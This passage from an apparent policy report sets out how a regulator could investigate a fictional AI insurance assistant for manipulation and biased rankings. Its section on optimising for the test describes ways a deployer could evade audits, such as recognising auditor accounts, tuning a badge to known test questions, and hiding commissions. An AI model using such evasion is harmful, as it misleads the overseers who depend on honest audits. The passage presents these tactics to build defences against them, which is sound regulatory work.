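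Regulators probably hear more about false alarms than about misses. If they ban a harmless feature, the company will complain, and its users may too. Nobody complains about Fennel's ranking, because the people who overpaid don't know they did. A regulator who set priorities by counting complaints would therefore give hidden commissions too little attention.

Some practices have so little legitimate use that it isn't worth waiting for an experiment before banning them. For example, a rule against promising information the assistant doesn't have would rarely hurt an honest company. A rule against any message after a goodbye would be simpler to enforce, but it would also block the 41 useful reminders.

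Clumsy rules can also undermine public support for regulation. Domínguez de Olazábal fears this could happen with off switches for addictive features, as it did with cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people's frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law.

### When companies optimise for the test

A company that knows how a regulator will test it can improve its score without helping users. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Fennel's company could similarly recognise the auditor's accounts and give plain goodbyes only to them.

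The company could also use subtler methods. It could tune its badge on the auditor's 1,000 questions, so that the badge worked only for those questions. It could equalise commissions but have insurers pay it "marketing support" for the plans that sell best. It could have Ruth mention the urgent matter one message before users usually leave, so that an auditor who studied only goodbyes would miss it. It could ask buyers about regret without telling them that a cheaper plan existed.

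Satisfaction scores are especially easy to improve. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbot users rated the experience higher than search-page users did, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

The best defence is a measure that the company can improve only by improving the product. A badge can do well on questions the company has never seen only if it tracks reliability to some extent, so a company that optimises for that result is doing what the regulator wants. The auditor should publish her method but keep the questions secret, replace them for each audit, and use accounts and devices that look like ordinary customers'. She should ask the company to disclose every payment it receives from insurers, not only those it calls commissions. She should also measure final outcomes, such as what people paid for their cover, because these include the effect of any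 new tactic.

The law can help by making evasion a violation in itself. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital rules. Moving the delaying message to a different moment could violate that article, although the regulator would still have to show that the message had the same effect there.

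### An order of tests

Some tests take an afternoon and others take months, so an investigator should start with the quick ones and stop when she has enough evidence to act.

| Step | Evidence needed | What it could settle about Fennel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the features with specific rules | Screens, advertisements, terms of use | Whether the AI notice and consent request are adequate |
| 2. Grade answers and record the signals on each | Access to the product and about 1,000 questions with known answers | Whether the badge and citations track reliability |
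| 3. Run scripted conversations | 200 goodbyes and 500 invented customers | How often Ruth delays people for nothing, and whether the recommendations look biased |
| 4. Survey what people understand | About 1,000 people in two groups | What "verified" and "your best match" imply |
| 5. Examine records and change the payments | Legal powers or the company's cooperation | Why the company chose Ruth, and whether commissions move the ranking |
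| 6. Run a randomised experiment on decisions | About 2,000 users, with their aims beforehand and their regrets afterwards | Whether Ruth and the delayed goodbye work against users |
| 7. Follow users for months | More than 1,000 people in each group | Whether people become dependent on Ruth |

The badge case and a deception case about the empty promises at goodbye are both ready after the fourth step. The commission case needs the fifth step, because an outsider can find that the recommendations are expensive but can't prove why. Ruth's case needs the sixth. The seventh is hard to justify for a product that most people use for a few weeks a year, though it would be essential for a companion chatbot.

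On the first day, the investigator should order Fennel's company to preserve its records, even if she never needs to read them. Companies routinely rewrite prompts and delete old test results.
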